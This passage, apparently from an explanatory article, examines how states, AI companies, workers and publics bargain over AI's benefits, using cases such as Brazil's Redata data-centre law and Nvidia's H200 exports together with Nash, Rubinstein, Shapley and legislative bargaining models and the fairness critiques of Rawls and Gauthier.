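# Bargaining Among States, Companies and Publics Over Who Benefits from Advanced AI

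## What does it mean to govern advanced AI by bargaining?

Governing AI by bargaining means settling who benefits from the technology, and on what terms, through agreements among the people and institutions that control what its developers need. A company that builds AI models needs electricity, chips, land, data, customers and legal permission. Governments, workers, landowners and voters control much of that and can ask for something in return. Interest in this approach comes from a worry that advanced AI (general-purpose systems at least as capable as today's best) could create very large gains that go mainly to a few companies, their investors and their home countries.

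Brazil made an offer of this kind in September 2026, when President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed a law creating Redata, a special tax regime for data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI models. A company that joins stops paying several federal taxes, including import duty, on the equipment it buys. *Nova lei cria incentivo fiscal para instalação de datacenters no Brasil*, a notice from the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house, lists three conditions the company must meet in return. It must run entirely on renewable or low-emission power. It must also direct at least 10% of the capacity it installs under the regime to the domestic market, scientific institutions or public bodies, or else put an extra 10% of the equipment's value into research and development. Finally, it must invest 2% of the equipment's value in Brazil, with at least 40% of that sum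 going to digital projects in the North, Northeast and Centre-West. A company that buys R$1 billion of servers would have to invest R$20 million, including at least R$8 million in those regions.

Brazil's government expects to forgo about R$5.2 billion in tax in 2026 and R$1 billion in each of the next two years, according to Senado Federal's *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026). The listed conditions for the tax break don't include a discount for Brazilian users or a share of profits for the state. In a more ambitious bargain of this kind, the state would offer power supply and permits in return for both.

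Bargaining is negotiation in which each party can refuse, and agreement leaves each better off than refusal would. Brazil's Redata scheme barely fits that definition, since Congress wrote the terms and a company can only accept or reject them. Still, both sides could refuse. A company can build in another country, and Congress had already turned the scheme down once. The government first introduced it in a 2025 provisional measure, which found no support in Congress and lapsed without a vote.

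A made-up case illustrates the terms negotiation theorists use for such deals. Suppose a Brazilian site is worth R$500 million more to a company than its next-best site abroad, and hosting it costs the Brazilian public R$200 million in lost tax and new power lines. The *gains from agreement*, the extra value that exists only if the parties agree, are then R$300 million. Any payment from the company to the state between R$200 million and R$500 million leaves both better off, so we can know that a good deal exists and still know very little about who will get how much. Each side's *fallback* is what it gets without an agreement. The company's is the site abroad, and Brazil's is an empty plot or another tenant. *Leverage* is anything that improves a party's own fallback or worsens the other side's. If Chile now offers the company a site worth R$150 million more than its current fallback, the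 company gains leverage, and the most Brazil can get drops to R$350 million.

Rival applicants, by contrast, strengthen a government's bargaining position, but only if their projects are real. Machado da Costa (2026), in *Redata encontra fila de mais de 56 GW por energia*, reported a queue of more than 56 gigawatts of requests to power data centres in Brazil. The state's energy-planning company was trying to separate the real projects from those that might never be built.

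### Consultation, deliberation, command and markets

Bargaining differs from consultation because the parties have the power to refuse. In consultation, an authority hears people's views and then decides. Siddarth, in *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI*, proposes regular "alignment assemblies" through which members of the public would give input on AI risk assessments, access to models and the speed of deployment. A company might learn a lot from such an assembly and change its plans, but it could also ignore the result and release its model, because the participants hold nothing it needs.

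In deliberation, parties seek agreement by giving reasons, and a good argument should count no matter who makes it. The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, leans toward deliberation. Under the plan Finlay (2026) described in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, a panel of 40 researchers that all 193 member states had established would supply evidence, and the Dialogue would turn it into direction for policymakers. Bargainers give reasons too, but a party with a strong fallback can remain unpersuaded and walk away, while a party with an excellent case and nothing to withhold may get nothing.

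Under top-down governance, a government imposes rules, taxes or public ownership without the consent of the people they bind. Market-led governance leaves distribution to prices, competition and private contracts. Markets also rest on consent, since a customer can decline to buy, but nobody has to negotiate over distribution itself. For example, a subscriber pays the posted price for a chatbot, and the people whose jobs or electricity bills change as a result have no part in the sale.

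Real processes mix all of these. The US government controlled exports to China of the H200, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, by command, which gave it something to sell. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could export the chip if it paid 25% of the sales proceeds to the United States, as Caixin Global (2025) reported. The following month the export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would judge applications case by case. By late February Nvidia had a licence for a small number of chips, subject to a 25% duty and inspection in the US. It was still unclear whether Beijing would let them in, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). Both governments and Nvidia could each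 block the sale, so the price agreed between Washington and Nvidia had no value unless Beijing also consented.

Negotiation can also move towards law. After months of talks, the White House obtained a pledge from AI companies to pay for the power that their data centres require, whether or not they use it. ITPro's *Trump makes AI firms pay for power* adds that the companies promised to invest in nearby communities and to make their backup generators available during blackouts. E&E News' *What to know about Trump’s AI deal* reports that state and federal lawmakers from both parties doubted that much would change unless a judge could enforce the pledge. They objected more to its lack of legal force than to its terms. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) covers similar ground in Britain, with headings on electricity bills, local investment, environmental standards, jobs and security.

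### Where the idea comes from

The oldest model is the labour contract. The British social reformer Beatrice Webb introduced the term "collective bargaining" in 1891 for workers negotiating pay together. Workers do this because an employer can replace one of them far more easily than all of them. Internet governance added the practice of including companies, engineers and civil society groups alongside states. Siddarth proposes standard-setting bodies modelled on this practice for outside audits of AI.

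International benefit sharing is the deliberate transfer of AI resources, access or profits to countries that would otherwise get less. It began as something closer to charity than to bargaining. OpenAI put "broadly distributed benefits" first among the principles in its 2018 charter, without requiring anything in return. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes both altruistic and strategic motives. It also raises the possibility of "mutually-beneficial bargains" among states, which would widen access to AI's benefits while reducing shared risks. For instance, a country might get access to advanced systems on condition that it follows agreed safety protocols. Such a condition turns the transfer into an exchange, so what the recipient can refuse starts to matter.

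### What each party can withhold

Companies can withhold models and investment. OpenAI announced a British data-centre project, Stargate UK, in September 2025 and paused it the next April. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's reasons were industrial electricity prices more than four times US rates and an unfavourable regulatory environment around AI and copyright. A pause like this is both an ordinary business decision and a message to the government about what would get the investment restarted, and outsiders can rarely tell how much of each it is.

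States control the widest range of things that companies need: legal permission, chips, energy and access to their markets, though few states control all of them. Only the United States and a handful of others can use chip export licences as leverage, but almost any government can delay a permit. *Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision* (Stan, 2026) reported that a freeze on state permits in Texas threatened to push into 2027 the final investment decision on a gas-powered data centre that Chevron plans for Microsoft. A delay of a few months can cost a company more than a tax if it is racing its rivals.

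Local communities control land and, where planning law allows, can decide whether developers build on it. *Want an Animal Shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) describes developers trying to win over American towns with offers ranging from cash to a lazy river. A town has little leverage if the next town will accept the project, but developers find it harder to avoid opposition from voters across a whole state or country. OpenAI announced a compact with data-centre communities in the week of the US midterm elections of November 2026, after what *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake* (Combs, 2026) presented as a political shock. The timing suggests that votes influenced the company, though it doesn't prove it. Publics can also stop using a company's products, but a company with hundreds of millions of users won't notice unless many people do so at once.

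Workers can withhold labour, but how much leverage this gives them depends heavily on the work they do. Electricians can delay a data centre by stopping work, while call-centre staff who strike against automation may give their employer another reason to automate. Writers, artists and programmers can withhold new work and, where the law gives them the right, permission to train models on it. They cannot take back work a company has already used, so their leverage over old work comes from courts and legislatures. OpenAI's complaint about British copyright rules is some evidence that such rights are worth having.

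*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) draws up the list differently, naming four actors: people, the state, enterprises and certain advanced AI systems. It includes AI systems on the grounds that they now influence decisions enough to count as centres of power, without claiming that they are persons. For the study of bargaining, "people" is too broad a category, since it groups together electricians, novelists and the neighbours of a data centre, who have different things to bargain with and may want opposite outcomes. An AI system would count as a bargaining party only if it could accept or refuse terms on its own behalf. The paper's list of kinds of power is more useful, as it includes influence over knowledge and public narratives alongside economic, legal and physical power. For example, if people consult a company's chatbot about a proposed deal, the company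 may affect what they ask for without withholding anything.

### What a deal can share

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three kinds of things that can be transferred. *Development resources* are the inputs for building AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. *Access* is the use of finished systems through an app, a programming interface or a model that anyone can download. *Financial proceeds* are money from AI, such as a share of a company's profits or of tax revenue. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in a summary also titled *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, give an example of each: a pool of computing power funded jointly by several countries, like the physics laboratory CERN; lower prices in poorer countries; and a fund that buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends internationally.

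Loose wording can hide which of these a party has obtained. In 2025, the United Arab Emirates made a deal with OpenAI for nationwide access to ChatGPT. The Jerusalem Post's *UAE signs partnership with OpenAI for nationwide ChatGPT access* includes the company's clarification that this did not mean free personal subscriptions. The premium version then cost $20 a month. The deal gave residents permission to use the product, but any saving would have required a separate term.

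A *say in decisions* is a fourth thing to share, beyond GovAI's three. Dennis and colleagues recommend that low- and middle-income countries be represented in AI governance, but as a next step rather than as a benefit to share. The case for treating it separately comes from *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023), which distinguishes wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider distribution of its profits, and democratic control over how people use, develop and regulate it. These aims can conflict. An AI tool for drug discovery would directly help a fairly small circle of researchers, and a malicious user could use it to find new toxins. Wider access would be the worse outcome in that case, and someone needs the authority to decide that. A public with a say might restrict the tool and share the medicines.

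People can receive money from AI with almost no say in how it is distributed. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal that Seger and colleagues discuss, an AI company would commit in advance to donating part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. A separate "Distributor" would choose which projects to fund. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund within the company, subject to stockholders' approval. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, noted that AI companies making such plans had not yet settled who would choose the beneficiaries. Anthropic's pledge could be worth a great deal, but it is a gift that the eventual recipients did not negotiate, and they have no agreed means of objecting if the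 terms change. A vote over the fund would also give them leverage in the next round of bargaining.

### Two meanings of "the majority"

People who want AI to benefit the majority may mean most people within a country, rather than the owners and senior staff of AI companies. Or they may mean most of the world's population, who live in the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that have little part in leading AI development. Some writers call these countries the Global Majority. Dennis and colleagues identify a worry behind each meaning. The first is that the gains will go to owners of capital rather than workers, and the second is that they will go to high-income countries rather than poorer ones.

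A deal between AI companies and one government can share the gains with that country's citizens and still leave out people elsewhere. In July 2026, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated the idea of leading AI companies giving 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the stake at 1 to 5% and said it was meant for a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund that would share its returns with citizens. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may be seeking insurance in return against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. If the plan worked as described, it could serve most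 Americans, but Americans are only about 4% of humanity, and a user in Lagos or Dhaka whose subscription helped produce the profits would get no dividend.

The opposite failure is just as possible. A government in the Global Majority can win computing capacity that only its ministries and a few large firms use. The country's share of AI's benefits then rises, but most citizens notice no change. Under Redata, Brazil gets a claim on a tenth of the new capacity, or research money instead, and Brazilian taxpayers bear the cost of the exemption. Whether most Brazilians gain overall depends on who buys that capacity and at what price, and the conditions listed in the law let the companies set the price.

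## What decides how a bargain divides the gains?

In the made-up Brazilian case, any payment between R$200 million and R$500 million would leave both the company and the public better off. Economists used to think that bargaining skill determined where the payment fell within such a range, and they had little to say about that skill. In 1950 the American mathematician John Nash showed that a few assumptions about rational bargainers single out one division. Later theorists changed his assumptions to allow for impatience, larger groups, votes and secrets. Their results help explain why a party that contributes a lot can get very little.

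### Half the gains each, on top of the fallback

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two parties who can gain by cooperating and who know what each will get if they don't. His solution is the deal that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks:

(x − a) × (y − b)

Here x and y are what the two parties get from the deal, and a and b are their fallbacks. All four numbers measure utility, meaning how much a party values an outcome, taking into account its attitude to risk.

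Nash showed that the product formula is the only one that meets four requirements. The parties should not pass up a deal that both would prefer. Parties in identical positions should get identical results. The units used to measure each party's utility should not affect the outcome. If the parties lose some options that they would not have chosen anyway, their choice should stay the same.

The proof begins by rescaling the two parties' utilities so that the deal with the highest product is worth exactly 1 to each. No available deal can then be worth more than 2 in total, because some lottery between it and the highest-product deal would have a higher product. If every deal worth up to 2 in total were available, the parties' positions would be identical, so they would choose 1 each. Removing the deals that are not really available takes away only options they did not choose, so they still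 choose 1 each.

If each party values every extra unit of money equally, the formula gives each its fallback plus half the gains from agreement. In the Brazilian case, the company would pay R$350 million and each side would gain R$150 million.

Suppose that a company and a state have 100 to divide. The company's fallback is 40 and the state's is 10, so the gains from agreement are 50. If they split those gains equally, each gets 25 on top of its fallback, which makes 65 for the company and 35 for the state. Now suppose the state cuts the company's fallback to 20, perhaps by persuading a neighbouring government not to host the project. The gains from agreement rise to 70, and an equal split of them leaves the company with 55 and the state with 45. The state is 10 better off, although it has produced nothing new and its own fallback is still 10.

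The split depends on the gap between the two fallbacks. The company's share is half of 100 plus half the amount by which its fallback exceeds the state's, so a threat that would lower both fallbacks by 20 leaves the split at 65 and 35. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his theory to parties who choose their threats before they bargain. This extension requires each party to be bound to carry out its threat even when doing so hurts it. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the same parties deal with each other repeatedly. Governments and AI companies negotiate repeatedly over permits, taxes, public contracts and export licences, so a government that backs down once may do worse the next time.

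Theorists represent unequal bargaining power by dropping the requirement that identical positions bring identical results. The parties then maximise (x − a)^p × (y − b)^(1−p), where p is the company's weight. At p = 0.7 the company takes 70% of the gains, so it gets 75 and the state gets 25. But some value of p will fit any division of the gains, so saying that the company had more bargaining power doesn't explain the result without an account of where that power came from.

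Nash also assumed that the parties are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. Real negotiators fall short of this even in simple settings. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) note in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* that people fix on opening offers and often accept an early agreement rather than look for a better one. AI adds a harder problem. Nobody knows what a data centre or a leading model will be worth in five years, so the parties may disagree about the size of the gains as well as how to split them.

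### Caution, and two other rules

Fear of losing the deal lowers a party's share. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides bargain over the tariff the country may keep on EU goods, from zero, which the EU wants, to some maximum. Both prefer any of these tariffs to a failed application. If neither side minds risk, Nash's solution sets the tariff at half the maximum. If the country is risk-averse, so that each further rise in the tariff is worth less to it than the one before, the tariff in this example falls to a third of the maximum.

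The reason lies in how much risk of collapse each side would accept to win one more percentage point. At a tariff of one half, the EU would accept about a 2% chance of collapse and the cautious country only about 1%, so the EU can push harder. At one third, both would accept about 1.5%, so neither can push the other any further.

A government with one big project at stake has more to lose if talks fail than a company with 20 possible sites. Kıbrıs adds that a party does best under Nash's rule by acting as if it didn't mind risk, so ministers have a reason to look relaxed. But caution can help a party when the agreement itself is a gamble. If a cautious town must build power lines for a data centre that could close within a few years, it will sign only if the company offers it better terms.

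Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. If a law forbids the state to collect more than 40 in the original case, where the company's fallback is 40 and the state's is 10, the company could still gain up to 50 but the state only 30. Nash's solution remains 65 and 35, because the law still allows that split. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the two sides share the gains in the ratio 50 to 30, which gives the company about 71 and the state about 29. The cap lowers the state's share by about 6, even though the state would have received only 35 without it. That seems realistic to mediators of ordinary negotiations, because a company that knows the other side's ceiling will treat a demand near it as extreme.

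The egalitarian rule gives both parties equal gains in utility, and neither party loses under it when the range of possible deals grows. But it requires comparing one party's utility with the other's, and no agreed scale exists for comparing a company's satisfaction with a nation's. If the EU in Kıbrıs's example cared twice as much about every point of the tariff, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would stay at one half, because both ignore the scale of each side's utility. The egalitarian tariff would rise to two thirds to keep the EU's gain equal to the country's. In plain money cases without caps, however, all three rules give the same answer, so the fallbacks usually matter more than the choice of rule.

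### Patience is a source of power

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled the offers and counter-offers that Nash had left out. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes Rubinstein's model and later models based on it. In his model, two parties take turns proposing a division. If one rejects an offer, a round passes before it can make its own. Each party has a discount factor, d, which is the value to it now of one unit received in the next round. A party with d = 0.95 loses 5% of the value with every round of delay.

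The proposer should offer just enough to make waiting pointless. Let x be the share that party 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share that party 2 keeps when it proposes. Party 2 will accept 1 − x if that equals d2 × y, the present value of making its own offer next round. Likewise, party 1 will accept 1 − y if that equals d1 × x. Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1d2)

With d1 = 0.95 and d2 = 0.80, party 1 gets 0.20 / 0.24, or 83%, if it makes the first offer, and 79% if party 2 does. Its large share therefore comes mostly from its greater patience. If both parties had d = 0.95, the first proposer would get only 51%. In all these cases the parties agree at once, because they foresee what they would lose by delaying.

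The model also gives the weights in Nash's formula a meaning. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears and the result approaches a Nash solution whose weights reflect each party's patience (81% and 19% in this example). If the parties hurry because outside events might end the talks, and both face the same risk, the weights are equal. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) established this link between offers and Nash's solution for both impatience and the risk that talks end.

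It is hard to tell which party is more patient in AI bargaining. A company with large cash reserves can outlast workers who need their wages, but it may be in more of a hurry than the state if it is racing its rivals. Elections make governments impatient too. The split also depends on how delay hurts each party. If each loses a fixed sum per round instead of a percentage, the one that loses less takes everything when it goes first, however small the difference. Rubinstein's model also assumes that the prize stays the same size apart from losses from delay, but the value of an AI deal may grow during the talks, and new AI models may change what each side would get without a deal before anyone signs.

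A party's fallback can mean what it gets while talks drag on or what it gets by walking away for good, and the two affect the split differently. Suppose a state and a company, equally patient, are negotiating over 100. Neither earns anything during the talks, but the company could leave for another site worth 40. Treating that 40 as the company's fallback in Nash's formula gives the company 70. But the company would get 50 even without the other site, so its threat to leave for 40 isn't credible and the split stays equal. If the other site were worth 60, the state would have to match it, leaving the company with 60 and the state with 40.

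*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested this prediction, and the prediction did well against the usual calculation. The earlier split of 65 and 35 is therefore right only if the 40 and 10 are what the parties receive during a dispute, or when outside events end it. A better site in Chile limits what Brazil can charge, but doesn't lower the price if the company already prefers Brazil's terms. A frozen licence is a stronger source of bargaining power because it costs the company money every day that the talks continue. The result depends on timing, however. If a party can end the talks as soon as the other side refuses, as it can by hanging up a telephone, a "final offer" may work after all.

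### Why it pays to organise

Rubinstein's model no longer gives a single answer when a third party joins. If all three must consent, and each values next round's money at least half as much as today's, any division can be stable. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley had earlier proposed a method that ignores the order of offers. A party's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to the group when it joins, taken over every order in which the parties could join. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) applies it to landowners, labourers and traders.

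Suppose a company, a state and organised workers can produce 100 together. The company can produce 60 with only the state, or 40 with only the workers. The state and the workers produce nothing without the company, and no party produces anything alone. The three parties can join in six possible orders.

| Order of joining | Company adds | State adds | Workers add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, state, workers | 0 | 60 | 40 |
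| Company, workers, state | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| State, company, workers | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| State, workers, company | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Workers, company, state | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Workers, state, company | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **50** | **30** | **20** |

If the workers become replaceable, perhaps because an AI system can do their jobs, the company and the state can produce the full 100 without them. The workers then add to output in only one of the six orders, when they join the company before the state does. Total output stays at 100, but the workers' share falls from 20 to about 7, while the company's rises to about 57 and the state's to about 37.

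The workers may not get even 7. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) contrasts the Shapley value, which theorists usually treat as a recommendation, with the *core*, the set of divisions that no group can improve on by leaving. When the workers were needed, the split of 50, 30 and 20 was in the core. Once they are replaceable, the company and the state can make 100 without them and have no reason to accept 93, so every division in the core gives the workers nothing, whether or not they deserve a share.

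Shapley's example of a glove market shows how much people can gain by bargaining together. A left and a right glove together sell for $1, and a single glove is worthless. If one trader has a left glove and eight traders have one right glove each, the Shapley value gives the first trader 89 cents and the other eight 11 cents between them. The trader with the left glove is like a company, and the other eight are like people who could each do the same job. If the eight form a union and bargain as a single party, neither side can earn anything without the other, and the union gets 50 cents.

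Forming a union would leave the workers worse off if the company needed all eight of them. Nine indispensable parties would each get a ninth of the dollar, so the workers would get 89 cents in total by bargaining separately but only 50 as a union. A union therefore helps workers most when an employer can easily replace them one by one, but it no longer helps once automation can replace all of them.

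The calculation requires a known value for every possible group of parties, and it assumes that the parties can pay each other freely and lose nothing by carrying out threats. AI negotiations fit these conditions poorly. Nobody has measured what OpenAI would be worth without the American government's cooperation, and what one company and state can produce together depends on the deals their rivals make.

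### A majority can share with itself

Voting seems to spread the gains more widely, because no single party can block a deal. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models how a legislature divides a fixed sum under set rules for proposing and voting. In the simplest version, the chair picks a member at random to propose a division, and the others vote yes or no. If the proposal fails, the chair picks again.

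Among three members who are willing to wait, each can expect a third on average if the present proposal fails, so an offer of a third is enough to win a vote. The proposer needs one vote besides its own, so it offers a third to one ally, keeps two thirds and gives the other member nothing. With n members, where n is odd, and a shared discount factor d, the proposer keeps 1 − d(n − 1)/(2n). In an assembly of 101 patient members, the proposer keeps just over half, 50 allies get about 1% each, and the remaining 50 members get nothing. Impatience increases the proposer's share because its allies will settle for less. With three members and d = 0.80, that share rises to 73%.

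The excluded member could offer the ally 40% and keep 60%, which both would prefer. Serrano shows that any division of a fixed sum among three voters is open to such a counter-offer. The proposer avoids one only because members must vote yes or no immediately. If members could amend the proposal first, the proposer might have to share with more of them, though agreement could take longer.

A parliament that controlled a public wealth fund from AI profits could therefore spend it only on the districts of a bare majority. The gains would even out over many votes if every member were equally likely to propose the split, but they would even out much less if one government set the agenda for years. The model also assumes that the losers can't leave and take the money with them. A majority of countries might vote for a generous global AI fund, but it would raise little if the United States and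 its companies stayed out.

### Why good deals fail

So far, each party has known what a deal is worth to the other. Suppose instead that a permit is worth 80 to a company, that granting it costs the state 60, and that each knows only its own figure. The company hints that it would pay at most 65 and the state insists that its costs are 75, so they fail to agree and lose a joint gain of 20.

A better procedure can reduce such losses but can't always remove them. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves this for a buyer and a seller with independent private valuations. When it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both, no procedure can ensure that every worthwhile trade happens while leaving both sides free to refuse and using no outside subsidy. The procedure must reward each side for not exaggerating, and the two rewards can add up to more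 than the gains from the trade. But if everyone knows that the permit is worth at least 70 to the company and costs the state at most 60, a fixed price of 65 always works.

The losses are often moderate. If the company's value and the state's cost are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the best procedure completes a deal only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, which loses about 16% of the possible gains. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that the loss is at most half the possible gains whenever the buyer's median value exceeds the seller's median cost. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia) finds that the losses can disappear if the parties are risk-averse enough. Having many buyers and sellers also reduces the losses. This helps with data-centre sites, where many towns face many developers, but much less with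 advanced chips or leading models, which only a few companies sell.

Rational parties may delay agreement even when they are fully informed. *Perfect equilibria in a negotiation model* shows that this can happen when the parties are patient enough and their earnings during a dispute depend on how they act while it lasts, as in a strike or an export ban.

Holdouts are another obstacle. If a developer needs ten adjoining plots for a project that would create 100 in extra value, the last owner to sell can ask for almost all of whatever is left, so each owner wants to be last. If all ten owners demand 20 each, the total of 200 exceeds the value the project would create, and the developer gives up. The same problem can arise in any deal that needs everyone's consent, as Nvidia's H200 sales to China did.

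In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) studied whether players who can sign and cancel agreements will end up in one agreement that covers everybody, such as a global carbon market. Such an agreement lasts once they reach it. They are certain to reach it if there are only three players, if they are impatient enough, or if they have less at stake in how they divide the gains than in their own shares of the extra output. In other cases, it is not known whether they might keep forming and dissolving smaller blocs for ever. The danger is that the players who must sign the full agreement at a given moment are the ones its terms disfavour.

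Heitzig points out that parties lose less by holding out when talks move faster. If they hand the search for a deal to automated negotiators that exchange offers in seconds, they lose almost nothing by refusing again. Many of the model's encouraging results about reaching agreement depend on unlimited payments between players, which few finance ministries could promise.

Finally, a deal may be excellent for the parties and bad overall. If a company and a town gain 30 from a data centre while households elsewhere pay 50 more for electricity, the deal passes every test in Nash's theory, which counts only the parties to the deal, but leaves society 20 worse off. Heitzig gives a case from carbon trading in which a large seller of permits earns more in a market that excludes a competitor than in a global one. An AI company and its home government could likewise profit from an agreement that keeps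 chips from other countries, partly because those countries lose. According to the Coase theorem, the outsiders would pay for a better arrangement if negotiating took no time or money. But bringing them into the talks takes both, and each new party with a veto might hold out for more.

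## Is a bargained share a fair share?

In bargaining theory, the party with the worst fallback usually gets the least, whatever the reason for its weakness. The last section's 65–35 split between a company and a state would be the same whether the company had earned its strong position through good engineering or the state was poor because another country had plundered it.

### Rawls's objection to threat advantage

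In 1955 the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used bargaining theory to divide playing time fairly between two musicians who disturb each other. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather they both play at once than neither play, while Luke, a pianist, would rather have silence. Matthew therefore has less to fear if they fail to agree, so Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17.

The American philosopher John Rawls (1958) extended the example in *Justice as Fairness*. If Matthew were a drummer who didn't care whether Luke was playing, the same method would let him drum whenever he liked. "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness," Rawls wrote. He accepted game theory as an account of how self-interested people might behave, but he objected that anyone who starts from the parties' existing preferences and positions has left morality out.

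Rawls wanted people to agree on principles for judging complaints before they knew which disputes would arise. Each person would then choose rules as if an enemy were going to assign him his place under them. Rawls thought such people would accept an inequality only if everyone gained from it. He later developed this into the *difference principle*, under which any departure from an equal division of income should benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a passage in which Rawls wrote that the conditions for a fair agreement "must eliminate the bargaining advantages" that build up in any society over time.

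The same bargaining rule can produce different results from different starting points. Suppose a country has two groups of equal size, the owners of AI companies and everyone else, and can choose among three tax rates.

| Tax on AI profits | Income of each owner | Income of everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 10 |
| Medium | 30 | 20 |
| Low | 50 | 13 |

If failed talks would leave the owners with 25 and everyone else with 5, the product of the two groups' gains is 75 under the medium tax and 200 under the low tax, so Nash's rule selects the low tax. If failure would leave both groups with 10, the product is 200 under the medium tax and 120 under the low tax, so the rule selects the medium tax. A critic of bargaining could therefore accept Nash's rule and object only to the fallbacks. The difference principle selects the medium tax, because 20 is the most that the worse-off group can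 get. Rawls thought the strongest rival to his principle was one that maximises average income while guaranteeing a minimum. With a minimum of 12, that rival selects the low tax.

Rawls meant his principles for whole systems of rules, and he warned against requiring each transaction to be just in itself. A town that gets poor terms from a data-centre developer may have a stronger complaint against the tax and planning laws that made it weak than against the developer. Rawls also assumed the parties were equal enough in power that none could dominate the others. A leading AI company and a small country often don't meet that condition.

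### Gauthier's attempt to get fairness from bargaining

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that self-interested people would reach fair terms by bargaining. *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (Gauthier, 1979) gives the example of factories that pollute the air. Each saves money by polluting, whatever the others do, but the total damage may cost them more than they save. If so, they have selfish reasons to accept limits on their own pollution, perhaps with payments to any factory that would otherwise lose out.

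Gauthier's rule for choosing among such agreements starts with the range of results each party could hope for, from what it would get without an agreement to the most it could get while the others still gain something. A party's concession is the fraction of this range that it gives up. Gauthier argued that rational bargainers choose the deal in which the largest concession is as small as possible. With only two parties, this gives the same result as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, so it also rewards a strong fallback, however a party came by it.

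Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, limited what could count as a starting position for bargaining. He ruled out positions based on the parties' threats or on the results of selfish behaviour without cooperation. He required that parties not better themselves by worsening the situation of others, and called this the *proviso*, after John Locke's requirement that people who take land leave "enough, and as good" for others. Gauthier's reason, quoted in Lehning's *Right Constraints?*, was that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position".

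In one of the earlier results, the state got a larger share by persuading a neighbouring government not to host the company's project. Gauthier's proviso seems to rule out that gain, because the state made it by worsening the company's position.

The proviso is harder to apply to an AI company that trains a model on a translator's work and then takes her customers. She is worse off than if the company didn't exist, but so is any business that loses to a better rival. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know what the translator owned to begin with. Gauthier tried to derive property rights from the proviso. *Liberties, Not Rights*, a paper on Gauthier and the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, argues that his derivation fails and that his principles give people wide freedom to use physical materials but few rights to stop others from interfering. If that is right, we can't use the proviso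 to settle which assets a company may count as its own before talks begin.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes two further problems. Even if nobody had gained by harming others, unequal talents could let some people dominate the rest. And self-interested bargainers have no reason to include people who can neither contribute nor cause trouble, which may leave out severely disabled people and the global poor. A country with no chips, little useful data and few paying customers would be in the same position.

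Gauthier's limit on starting positions seems fair, but self-interest alone probably wouldn't lead a strong party to accept it. A company that gained by harming others would give up its advantage only if enough of them refused to deal with it otherwise. In 2013, Gauthier stopped treating the foundation of morality as a bargaining problem.

### Five arguments for a share without leverage

Another approach is to ask what people are entitled to, even if they have nothing to withhold. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh both work at the AI company Google DeepMind, but the paper doesn't represent the company's views.

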